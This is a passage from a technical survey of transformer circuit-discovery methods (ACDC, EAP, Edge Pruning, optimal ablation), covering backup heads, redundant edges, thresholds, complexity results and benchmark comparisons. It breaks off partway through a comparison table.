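| Effect after disabling the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

The improvement depended on disabling the right heads. When Gong and colleagues instead disabled each of 16 other sets of three heads that caused similar damage and lay at similar depths, CoAx scored only 0.40 on average. To check that the backups carry out the repair, they disabled the Name Movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

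CoAx must start from a known primary set, and it ranks heads instead of edges. The IOI test also favours CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by disabling the Name Movers and looking for heads whose contribution changed. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the rank correlation between CoAx scores and measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

ACDC also measures edges with other parts of the model disabled, but the disabled parts are edges it has already discarded. It restores every edge it keeps, so a backup for a kept edge stays inactive throughout the search. CoAx instead disables the known circuit to see what becomes important without it.

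Not every circuit appears to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing an animacy circuit and running EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. In all four models, the new circuits had faithfulness near zero. The paper notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many edges or needed different data to detect. Removing the entire circuit can also disable a backup that shares its early steps. In IOI, for instance, the backup heads receive signals from the same S-Inhibition Heads as the Name Movers, so removing the whole circuit would probably stop both. The animacy result is therefore better evidence against a separate second route from input to output than against backups for individual parts.

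### Edges that affect later nodes but not the answer

An edge can also influence a later node without changing the final metric, even without redundancy. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

This can leave gaps in a circuit. Mueller discusses a circuit from Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists, whose nodes are learned features rather than whole heads. The circuit contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but no edges showing how the model computed that feature. When Mueller changed the metric from the model's output to the feature's activation, earlier features appeared that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Including every such local dependency would make the circuit too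 large to interpret, so he recommends keeping only some.

### Does it matter if a circuit leaves out a backup?

One defence of ACDC and EAP is that a dormant backup doesn't affect the answer on the unpatched prompt. In the model with P and B, the answer comes from P, and B sends nothing. A circuit without B is correct if the aim is to explain how the model produces this answer on this prompt. Adding B would instead describe what the model could do after an intervention.

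Rushing and Nanda partly support this view. Disabling a head can put the model into a state that no real text would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. The rescaling in the final normalisation step looks like an example. They also point out that circuit discovery only needs to decide which components matter. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so partial repair is unlikely to hide them, although it can change the decision about borderline ones.

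The defence does not apply to OR gates, because both inputs are active on the unpatched prompt and either one is enough. There is no basis for calling one the mechanism and the other a spare. When ACDC keeps one, the search order determines which. Real backups also aren't always fully dormant. Gong and colleagues' eight IOI backups contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before anyone disabled the Name Movers.

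Whether a head is dormant also depends on the prompts. Rushing and Nanda observed some of the IOI backup heads copying names on more general text, without any intervention. A circuit that omits these heads may describe the IOI prompts correctly but not explain how GPT-2 copies names in general. Mueller adds that some kinds of information may be more redundant than others. If so, methods that miss redundant parts would repeatedly overlook the same kinds of mechanism.

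The omission matters most when researchers use the circuit to predict what an intervention will do. If the circuit contains only P, they would expect disabling P to stop the behaviour, but B would compensate and the output would not change. Removing a behaviour from a model therefore requires finding its backups as well.

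## In what sense does this limit the size of the circuit?

Because one-edge tests can miss redundant edges and backups, they can return circuits that are smaller than the mechanisms they describe. Whether such tests limit the size of a circuit is less clear, partly because the phrase covers three separate claims:

1. The circuit omits part of the mechanism, because some edges show no effect when patched alone.
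2. When many weak edges share a behaviour, each one's effect falls below the threshold, so the search discards them all.
3. Finding edges that matter only in combination requires testing sets of edges, and there are too many sets to test.

The claim about omission is the most common. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that ACDC tends to miss some kinds of component, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* says that EAP can miss critical interactions because it uses a linear approximation. Several papers discuss how much computation it takes to test sets of edges, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved formal results about this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. The claim about weak edges appears to be rarer, but it follows directly from comparing each edge with a fixed threshold.

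No published work appears to state the overall claim directly. Among the nearest statements, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "pathway relevance cannot always be decomposed into independent edge scores", and *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) objects that scoring edges separately ignores their combined effects. Both statements concern which edges a method selects, and neither sets a limit on how many.

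### Edges that matter only as a group

On IOI, Gong and colleagues found that disabling the three Name Mover Heads and their eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while the effects of disabling each head alone added up to 0.67. For a random set of heads of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum, so the interaction is a property of this group rather than of heads in general.

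In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in edges. They identified an IOI circuit of three edges, using zeros as the replacement signal. Removing any one of the three left the circuit's performance essentially unchanged, so testing one edge at a time would make each seem dispensable. But removing all three from other IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance for a choice between two names. However, when they separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits that contained none of the three and used less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

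Such an omission makes a circuit smaller than the complete mechanism, but the circuit can still be large. If ten edges feed an OR gate, ACDC keeps only one of them, and the circuit may still contain thousands of edges from elsewhere in the model.

### Many weak edges

The calculations in this part are illustrations with invented models. Suppose a behaviour is worth 3.55 logits, which is close to GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on IOI. A number of parallel edges, $n$, share it equally, and their effects simply add up. Each edge then has an effect of $3.55/n$. If ACDC uses the logit difference as its metric and a threshold of $\tau = 0.05$, it keeps the edges only if

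$$\frac{3.55}{n} \ge 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le 71$$

With 71 edges, each has an effect of exactly 0.05 and ACDC keeps them all. With 72, each has an effect of 0.0493 and ACDC removes them all, leaving an empty circuit. The edges don't interact in this example, and every measurement is exact. The search fails because it compares each edge's effect with a fixed threshold and never checks the total.

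By this calculation, the threshold limits a circuit to 71 equal parallel routes, but it doesn't limit the number of edges in each route. Every edge in a chain carries the chain's whole signal. If the circuit is a single chain of 1,000 edges, patching any one of them removes all 3.55 logits, so ACDC keeps the entire chain. If the circuit has 71 parallel routes of ten edges each, all 710 edges have an effect of 0.05 and pass the test.

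The cap can also fail for parallel edges, because ACDC keeps every input to an AND gate, however many there are. Edges that oppose the behaviour also raise the cap. If supporting edges contribute 10 logits and opposing edges subtract 6.45, the total is still 3.55, but 200 supporting edges can each contribute 0.05.

KL divergence gives a different result because it is not additive. Near its minimum, it grows with the square of the change in the output. Suppose 100 equal edges carry a behaviour, and the loss after removing $k$ of them is

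$$D_k = \left(\frac{k}{100}\right)^2$$

Removing the $k$-th edge then raises the loss by

$$D_k - D_{k-1} = \frac{2k-1}{10{,}000}$$

The first removal raises the loss by only 0.0001, and each later one raises it by slightly more. With $\tau = 0.01$, ACDC removes the first 50 edges it tests, since the fiftieth raises the loss by 0.0099. Removing another would raise it by 0.0101, so ACDC keeps the remaining 50. The resulting circuit has a loss of 0.25. Because the edges are identical, only the search order determines which half ACDC keeps.

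The result depends on how many edges share the behaviour. If $n$ equal edges share it and the loss is $(k/n)^2$, the same threshold gives:

| Edges sharing the behaviour | Effect of patching one in the full model | Edges removed | Edges kept | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 12 | 38 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.00004 | 112 | 38 | 0.56 |
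| 200 | 0.000025 | 200 | 0 | 1 |

In this model, ACDC keeps at most $1/(2\tau)$ edges, which is 50 at $\tau = 0.01$, so halving the threshold doubles the limit. Spreading the same behaviour over more edges eventually makes the circuit smaller, until ACDC keeps no edges.

Testing each edge only in the full model would do worse, as in the five-node example. Every effect in the last four rows is far below 0.01, so a search that removed all edges with such small effects at once would return an empty circuit.

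EAP uses no threshold when it keeps the top $k$ edges, but it still ranks each edge individually. In the first example, 72 edges together contribute 3.55 logits, but each ranks below a single edge that contributes 0.05. If stronger edges fill the top $k$, EAP leaves out all 72, however much they contribute together.

How often real models spread a behaviour this thinly probably depends on the task. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, removing the 20 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model tested. Removing other sets of 20 edges lowered it much less. This is evidence that a few strong edges are essential for that task, but many weak ones could also contribute. If every route passes through a few shared edges, removing those edges also disables the weak ones.

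### Small losses that add up

ACDC guarantees only that the final KL divergence is below $\tau$ times the number of edges removed. The full model in Conmy and colleagues' Docstring experiments has 1,377 edges.

| Circuit | Threshold | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
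| ACDC with logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Hand-made, specific edges | – | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Hand-made, eight heads with all connections | – | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |

At the higher KL threshold, ACDC removed 1,343 edges. The guaranteed upper limit on the divergence was almost 128, about 100 times the actual divergence, so the guarantee is too loose to predict the quality of a circuit.

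The totals still show that small effects add up to a noticeable change in the output. At $\tau = 0.005$, ACDC removes an edge only if that raises the divergence by less than 0.005, so a divergence of 0.33 requires more than 66 removals that each raised it. This assumes that Conmy and colleagues measured the final divergence on the same prompts that ACDC used in the search.

The two KL circuits also behave very differently. The 258-edge circuit has a slightly larger logit difference than the full model, while the 34-edge circuit has a negative one, meaning that it favours a wrong completion on average. Both came from the same algorithm, metric and prompts, so we can infer little about the mechanism from a circuit's size without knowing the threshold that produced it.

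A circuit with more edges is not always better. ACDC's 98-edge circuit beat the hand-made circuit of eight heads on both divergence and logit difference, with about a fifth as many edges. When Conmy and colleagues repeated the ACDC run with zeros as the replacement signal, it returned 177 edges, but the divergence rose to 3.35 and the logit difference fell to −2.9.

### How many sets are there to test?

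Testing edges one at a time is already slow, which limits the size of the model that researchers can study. Hanna and colleagues point out that this method scales poorly with model size, and *SafeSeek* notes that the computation required often restricts ACDC to smaller models. Wu and Barez found that ACDC took about five hours on an NVIDIA A100 to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. In a given model, a large circuit does not require many more tests than a small one, apart from the tests that ACDC can skip after it cuts off a node.

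The number of tests grows much faster when the search covers sets of edges. With a round figure of 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small, the numbers of pairs and triples are

$$\binom{32{,}000}{2} \approx 512 \text{ million}, \qquad \binom{32{,}000}{3} \approx 5.5 \text{ trillion}$$

The number of possible subgraphs is $2^{32{,}000}$, which has more than 9,600 digits.

Conmy and colleagues' main IOI run tested at most 11,611 edges in eight minutes, or about 24 per second. At that rate, testing every pair of edges would take about eight months, and testing every triple about 7,000 years. Faster hardware could make it practical to test every pair, but not every large set. A group of 72 weak edges, like the one in the first example, is far too large for an exhaustive search to find.

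A search could test only pairs of edges that enter the same node, as the interacting edges do in the gate examples. If each head's query, key and value inputs count as separate nodes, GPT-2 Small has about 1.6 million such pairs, or 0.3% of all pairs. Testing them would take about 19 hours at the same rate. But this search would miss interactions between a head's query and its key, and between a primary head and a backup head in a later layer.

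For two edges that share an input, Tan and colleagues give a version of the second-order interaction term that Zhang and Wang left out of their correction. If $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ are the changes that patching makes to the two signals, then

$$I(e_1, e_2) \approx \Delta m_1^\top Q\, \Delta m_2$$

Here $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the shared input, measured on the clean prompt. If the metric responds linearly to that input, $Q$ is zero and the edges do not interact. Otherwise, the interaction depends on both changes and on the rest of the computation, so it cannot be assigned to either edge alone.

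The formula also reduces the number of passes needed to estimate interactions. One extra backward pass gives $Q\,\Delta m_1$, and its dot product with every other change estimates how the first edge interacts with all the others at that input. The number of passes then grows with the number of edges instead of the number of pairs. But the approximation holds only for small changes. At an OR gate with both inputs on, the output is flat and $Q$ is zero, so the formula misses the interaction.

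Researchers can also patch a whole group of edges at once if they know which ones belong together. Wang and colleagues did this by hand when they disabled all three Name Mover Heads. A single run measures the joint effect of a group of any size, but finding the right group without prior knowledge of it takes a lot of computation.

### What the complexity results show

Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this cost. Their main problem is to find a sufficient circuit. Given a network $M$, an input $x$ and a limit $u$, the task is to find at most $u$ neurons that reproduce the network's output by themselves:

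$$C(x) = M(x), \qquad |C| \le u$$

They studied versions of this problem for one input and for all possible inputs, along with several related problems:

| Problem | One input or a given set of inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most $u$ neurons that suffice on their own | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find at most $k$ neurons whose patching produces a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
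| Find at most $k$ neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that removing up to $k$ neurons from a given group never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it cannot lose | Efficiently solvable | Unknown |

A problem is NP-complete if checking a proposed solution is easy but finding one is as hard as solving thousands of other problems with no known efficient algorithm. NP-hard problems are at least that difficult. The hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ are probably harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit involves considering every possible input.

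Sufficient circuits are hard to find even in shallow networks, and even when the circuit must be small. Checking every set of $s$ neurons in a network of $n$ takes roughly $n^s$ tests, and Adolfi and colleagues show that no algorithm is likely to avoid an exponent that grows with $s$. They also show that efficient algorithms cannot guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. All these results depend on standard but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

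Adolfi and colleagues note that ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. They suggest that it often gives useful results because it can solve the easier problem in the last row of the table, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break that behaviour, but the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary.

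They also point out that a form of binary search could find such a circuit with far fewer runs than ACDC. A simple version works as follows:

1. Put all the units in some order. Removing none of them preserves the output, while removing all of them presumably destroys it.
2. Remove the first half and run the network.
3. If the output is preserved, try removing more. If not, try removing fewer.
4. Halve the remaining range each time, until removing one more unit changes the output.

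With 32,000 units, this takes about 15 runs. It guarantees only a working circuit and one unit that the circuit needs, so the circuit could still be much larger than necessary.

The hardness results describe the worst case over all networks, so they don't rule out circuit discovery in language models. Training may produce networks with a structure that is easier to search, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for such structure in trained weights. Their proofs are about multilayer perceptrons with neurons as units, and most of them require the circuit to match the network's output exactly. Transformers contain such perceptrons, but ACDC and EAP search for edges between much larger components and accept an approximate match.

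The results also do not explain why testing edges one at a time would be worse than testing them together, because they apply to any efficient algorithm, including one that adjusts every edge at once. Testing all pairs is slow, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of edges, so the results do not rule it out.

They also leave some practical options open. Researchers can translate NP-complete problems into logical satisfiability problems, which existing solvers often handle well. Researchers can also test every subset of a small group of suspected backups. A group of ten has 1,024 subsets, and running all of them is easy even in a large network. The time grows quickly with the size of the group, but not with the size of the rest of the model.

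### Circuits that are larger than necessary

The problems so far would make a circuit too small, but one-edge scores can also make it too large. Suppose one edge adds 1 to a later node's input and another subtracts 1. Patching either edge alone changes the output, but patching both doesn't. A one-edge test with KL divergence keeps both edges, although a faithful circuit needs neither. EAP keeps them too, because it ranks edges by absolute score.

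Wu and Barez found a large excess of edges when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, whereas most earlier work averaged edge scores over many prompts for the same task. Wu and Barez used EAP-IG to score the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges in their graph, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and ARC Challenge benchmarks. For the corrupted prompt, they kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

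Ordinary faithfulness scores were unstable in this setting, often falling below 0 or rising above 1. Wu and Barez therefore used a bounded measure, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF). If $L_M(q)$ and $L_C(q)$ are the scores of the model and the circuit on query $q$, and $q'$ is the corrupted query, then

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_M(q) - L_C(q)}{L_M(q) - L_M(q')}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

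For instance, suppose the model scores 5 on the query and 1 on the corrupted version. Circuits that score 3.4 and 6.6 both have an NDF of 0.6, because each score is 1.6 away from the model's score of 5.

On MMLU astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, to beat randomly chosen edges. This could mean that the model really uses that many edges to answer a question, or that EAP-IG chooses poorly. Wu and Barez tested the second explanation with a method called Best-of-N:

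1. Write nine paraphrases of the question with GPT-4o.
2. Run EAP-IG separately on the original question and on each paraphrase, which gives ten sets of edge scores.
3. Build a circuit of the same size from each set.
4. Test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

For MMLU questions, the best circuits of 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, had an average NDF of 0.6. Circuits built from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 52%, to reach the same level. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best circuits of 5,000 edges had an NDF of about 0.4, which ordinary EAP-IG did not match even with 300,000 edges. The selection method was therefore the main reason so many edges were needed. An NDF of 0.6 still leaves much of each answer unexplained, so a fully faithful circuit may need many more than 5,000 edges.

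Because Best-of-N chooses a circuit by its score on the same question, part of its advantage could come from having ten attempts. Wu and Barez checked this by generating ten random circuits and keeping the best. On the astronomy questions, the best random circuit's NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Adding random noise to the original scores worked better than using random circuits but not as well as using paraphrases. They also tested the model without the edges of each chosen circuit, and the remaining model was about as faithful as a random circuit.

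Wu and Barez attribute EAP-IG's poor performance to noisy gradients and to interactions among edges, but their experiments do not separate the two. Using up to 1,000 integration steps did not help, so a coarse approximation of the gradient path is probably not the main cause. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did not help either. This is some evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, although averaging may also have lowered the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. Exact patching, as in ACDC, would show how much of the problem remains without gradients, but they considered ACDC too slow.

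Best-of-N still scores edges one at a time, but it improves on a single set of scores because its last step tests complete circuits. One-edge scores can therefore lead to a small and fairly faithful circuit, though a single set does not reliably do so. Methods that learn jointly which edges to keep can also reduce the number of unnecessary edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that one such method matches the faithfulness of ACDC and EAP circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges.

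### No fixed ceiling

The user can choose the size of the circuit, which is the strongest evidence against a limit on size. EAP returns as many edges as the user requests, and Wu and Barez requested up to 300,000 from a model with 386,713. Lowering ACDC's threshold similarly produces a larger circuit. On IOI, ACDC returned 443 edges at $\tau = 0.00398$, fewer than half of the 1,041 in the hand-made circuit. But some of Conmy and colleagues' larger experiments kept more than 10% of the model's edges, and 10% is about 3,300 edges, three times as many as in the hand-made circuit.

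Lowering the threshold also solves the problem of weak edges in the examples above. With 72 edges that share 3.55 logits, reducing $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.049 keeps them all. In the example with 100 equal edges and a squared loss, ACDC keeps every edge once $\tau$ is 0.0001 or less. But the circuit then also includes any other edge with an effect of that size, whether or not it helps to explain the behaviour.

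Lowering the threshold does not recover an edge whose measured effect is exactly zero, such as the first OR input that ACDC tests. It also does not recover an opposing edge whose removal improves the metric. EAP would add an OR edge with a score of zero only after every edge with a nonzero score. In trained models, redundant edges usually have small effects rather than none, so a very low threshold or a very large $k$ may eventually include them, but only after many edges that matter less to the behaviour.

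## Do methods that judge many edges together find better circuits?

A search can also optimise the choice of all edges at once. Most such methods train a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each edge's clean signal gets through. The model's weights stay fixed. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced Edge Pruning, which trains one number for every edge.

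### How a learned mask works

If $m_{uv}$ is the mask value of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the input to $v$ is

$$x_v = \sum_u \left[\, m_{uv}\, z_u + (1-m_{uv})\, z_u^{\text{corr}} \right]$$

Here $z_u$ is the output that $u$ computes during this run, and $z_u^{\text{corr}}$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A value of 1 leaves the edge clean, a value of 0 patches it completely, and 0.5 sends half of each signal. Training then goes as follows:

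1. Run the model on a batch of corrupted prompts and store every node's output.
2. Run the matching clean prompts with the current mask, and measure the KL divergence from the full model's output.
3. Add a penalty for keeping too many edges.
4. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of this total for every mask value, and move all the values a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat for a few thousand batches, then round each value to 0 or 1.

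The gradient of a metric $L$ with respect to one mask value is $(z_u - z_u^{\text{corr}})^\top \nabla_{x_v} L$. At the start of training, when every mask value is 1, this is the edge's EAP score with the sign reversed. EAP computes this score once and ranks the edges by it. Mask training repeatedly takes a small step and recomputes the gradients in the updated model, so each edge's mask value comes to depend on those of the other edges.

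Rounding can ruin a circuit if many values end up near 0.5. Edge Pruning therefore draws each value at random at every step, from a distribution that favours exact zeros and ones:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

The number $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $\log\alpha$. The edge is completely clean on 71% of draws when $\log\alpha = 3$ and completely patched on 71% when $\log\alpha = -3$.

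The penalty is $\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$, where $s$ is now the share of edges removed and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also change, so that the penalty keeps moving $s$ toward $t$. Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach very small circuits with edge values alone, so they added a second mask that can switch off all of a node's outgoing edges at once. After training, the program searches for a cutoff that keeps a share of edges equal to the average mask value. The cutoff is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

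With a mask, each node receives its own mixture of the earlier outputs instead of reading from a shared residual stream. The program therefore has to store every earlier output separately and add them up again for each node, which takes considerably more GPU memory.

### What the penalty does to an OR gate

Take the two-input OR gate from earlier, and let the loss be 1 minus the gate's output plus 0.1 for each edge kept.

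| Edges kept | Loss of faithfulness | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second input costs 0.1 and improves nothing, so the best mask drops it. Which input survives depends on small differences along the way. If the mask keeps the two edges independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected total is

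$$(1-p)(1-q) + 0.1\,(p+q)$$

Suppose $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.93$. The penalty pushes both down with a force of 0.1. Faithfulness pushes $p$ up with a force of $1-q = 0.07$ and $q$ up with a force of $1-p = 0.05$. Both fall, but $q$ falls faster, which strengthens the upward push on $p$. The gap widens until $p$ reaches 1 and $q$ reaches 0. Chen, Zhu and colleagues saw the same outcome when they ran Edge Pruning on their toy OR gate.

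Joint optimisation does not ensure completeness. ACDC drops the redundant edge because of the order in which it tests edges, whereas the mask drops it because the objective rewards dropping it, so a better optimiser would drop it more reliably.

Training a mask also discards weak edges when there are many of them. In the earlier example, $n$ equal edges shared a behaviour, and the loss after removing $k$ was $(k/n)^2$. With a penalty of 0.01 per edge kept, the best mask keeps 50 edges out of 100 and none out of 200, the same as ACDC at a threshold of 0.01. Setting a target size instead of a penalty prevents the empty circuit, but then the user decides how many edges to keep.

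The gain comes from edges that cancel each other, like the earlier pair that add and subtract 1 at the same node. ACDC keeps both edges, but a mask can lower both of their values together without changing the output, so the penalty reduces them to zero. In principle, joint optimisation should therefore find smaller circuits that are equally faithful, though not necessarily more complete.

### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

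Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods in GPT-2 Small on four tasks: IOI with a single sentence template, IOI with 30 templates, Greater-Than, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name, as in "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't". They used separate prompts for training, validation and testing, with 36,084 test prompts for multi-template IOI. Earlier work had often tested circuits on the same prompts used to find them.

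On that task, an Edge Pruning circuit with roughly 400 edges (98.8% left out) was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with roughly 1,050 (96.8% left out), and had as large a logit difference. Edge Pruning was also clearly more faithful on Greater-Than. On single-template IOI and pronouns, it was about as faithful as the other methods in larger circuits and slightly more faithful in small ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that those two tasks are simple enough for testing one edge at a time to work well.

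They also measured how the methods respond to more data, using multi-template IOI and circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's time barely changes because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 prompts. With 400 prompts, ACDC improved slightly to 0.88 but took more than 11 hours. EAP did not improve with more data, so its high divergence is not due to sampling noise.

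EAP is at a disadvantage on this measure because it cannot use KL divergence to score edges. But Edge Pruning's circuits also scored highest on the task metrics for all four tasks. More seriously, the comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which avoids some of EAP's worst failures.

Independent evidence agrees with the ACDC result. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) trained edge masks with a new sampling scheme, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). On IOI, UGS found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220. That circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality. At a similar number of edges, UGS's divergence was 48% lower than ACDC's. UGS also beat ACDC and EAP on Greater-Than, at every circuit size and with every replacement signal tested.

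In that comparison, ACDC used exact patches and the same divergence as UGS, so its extra edges come from judging edges one at a time, not from gradient errors. On IOI, this produces circuits about twice as large as the behaviour requires.

### What the smaller circuits leave out

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning with 12 random starting points on three of the tasks. The circuits were nearly the same in size and faithfulness, but any two shared only about 50–70% of their combined edges. The team concluded that some components may be vital and others redundant. The OR gate would produce this pattern, because different runs can keep different inputs.

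In a second check, Bhaskar and colleagues patched each edge of a circuit twice, once with the rest of the model intact and once with only the circuit running. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, but some other edges had a small effect only in the circuit. The researchers attribute this to backups that compensate for a patched edge in the full model but are missing from the circuit.

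These edges also show an advantage of training a mask, which can keep one of several redundant edges when ranking edges one at a time might keep none. Ranking by exact effects in the full model would put these edges last, yet Edge Pruning found that the circuit needed them.

Edge Pruning and ACDC both perfectly recovered the two circuits compiled with tracr when the replacement signal was zero, so those models are too easy to show which method is better.

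### A 13-billion-parameter model

ACDC would need almost 3.9 million tests to search CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find how the model evaluates expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They extracted one circuit for prompts that give an instruction and another for prompts that give three solved examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
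|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the model's edges and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy on their own type of prompt. The larger circuit contains 63% of the smaller circuit's edges, and each circuit works reasonably well on the other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much the same mechanism for both types of prompt.

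A circuit can be as accurate as the full model and still give different answers, because it can be right where the model is wrong. The two circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 90% and 91.25% of their own prompts, but the answer is always "True" or "False", so a circuit can agree on many prompts by chance. The experiment shows that a learned mask can find a tiny circuit in a large model, but without an EAP circuit of the same size to compare with, it doesn't show that ranking edges one at a time would have failed.

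Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours. Even at about 1,000 edges, the circuit was hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region, where a head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and a head in layer 10 uses the output. They left the rest for future work.

### Masks on nodes

Subnetwork Probing, one of the baselines in the first ACDC paper, also learns a mask. Cao, Sanh and Rush designed it to choose individual weights, as Li and Janson explain, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to choose nodes. A node mask has far fewer values to train, but it cannot distinguish an edge that matters from an idle one leaving the same head. Its lower scores against ACDC in 2023 are therefore weak evidence about how well edge masks work.

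### Does the replacement signal give answers away?

A learned mask adapts to whatever signals replace the missing edges. In IOI, the corrupted prompt's signals still carry information about grammar and word positions, so training can drop the edges that supply this information without making the circuit perform worse. The finished circuit then works only when the corrupted run supplies that information. Li and Janson point out that, in general, a corrupted signal depends on the prompt and may carry information useful for the task. One-edge tests share this weakness, but mask training adjusts all the edges at once and favors combinations that exploit it.

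Corrupted signals can also add misleading information. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, where the model loses information it needs. Replacing a signal about Mary with one from a prompt about Alice removes the information about Mary, but also passes information about Alice to later nodes. Only the effect of deletion shows how much the model relies on the original signal.

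Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the signal $A(x)$ with a constant $a^*$ that does as little damage as possible on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

$M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output with the signal set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from the normal output $M(x)$. A constant contains no information about the prompt. The best constant, $a^*$, never has a higher average loss than a replacement drawn at random without regard to the prompt, because the average loss over many values cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the signal's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

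On IOI, optimal ablation of a typical head or MLP did 11% as much damage as ablation with zeros, 33% as much as with the mean and 89% as much as with corrupted prompts. The gap between optimal ablation and corrupted prompts was wider for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower divergence than the best under corrupted prompts.

The choice of replacement also changes how good the hand-made circuits look. With mean, random or corrupted replacements, trained masks found circuits with fewer edges and about 85% lower divergence than the hand-made IOI circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the hand-made one. Much of the hand-made circuit's apparent weakness may therefore come from misleading signals on the edges outside it.

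ACDC and EAP cannot easily use this method, because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing, and retraining them for every candidate circuit would take too long. A method that learns a mask can train the constants while it chooses the edges. But the constants are extra parameters that the original model doesn't have, so some of the circuit's improvement could come from them rather than the edges it keeps.

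### Starting from attribution scores

Hybrid methods use a fast ranking to shorten the training of the mask. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* first runs EAP with a low cutoff, which removes only the edges with very small scores. It then converts the remaining scores into starting values for Edge Pruning. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, at about 94% of edges removed, the results were:

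| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | not given | 4 seconds |
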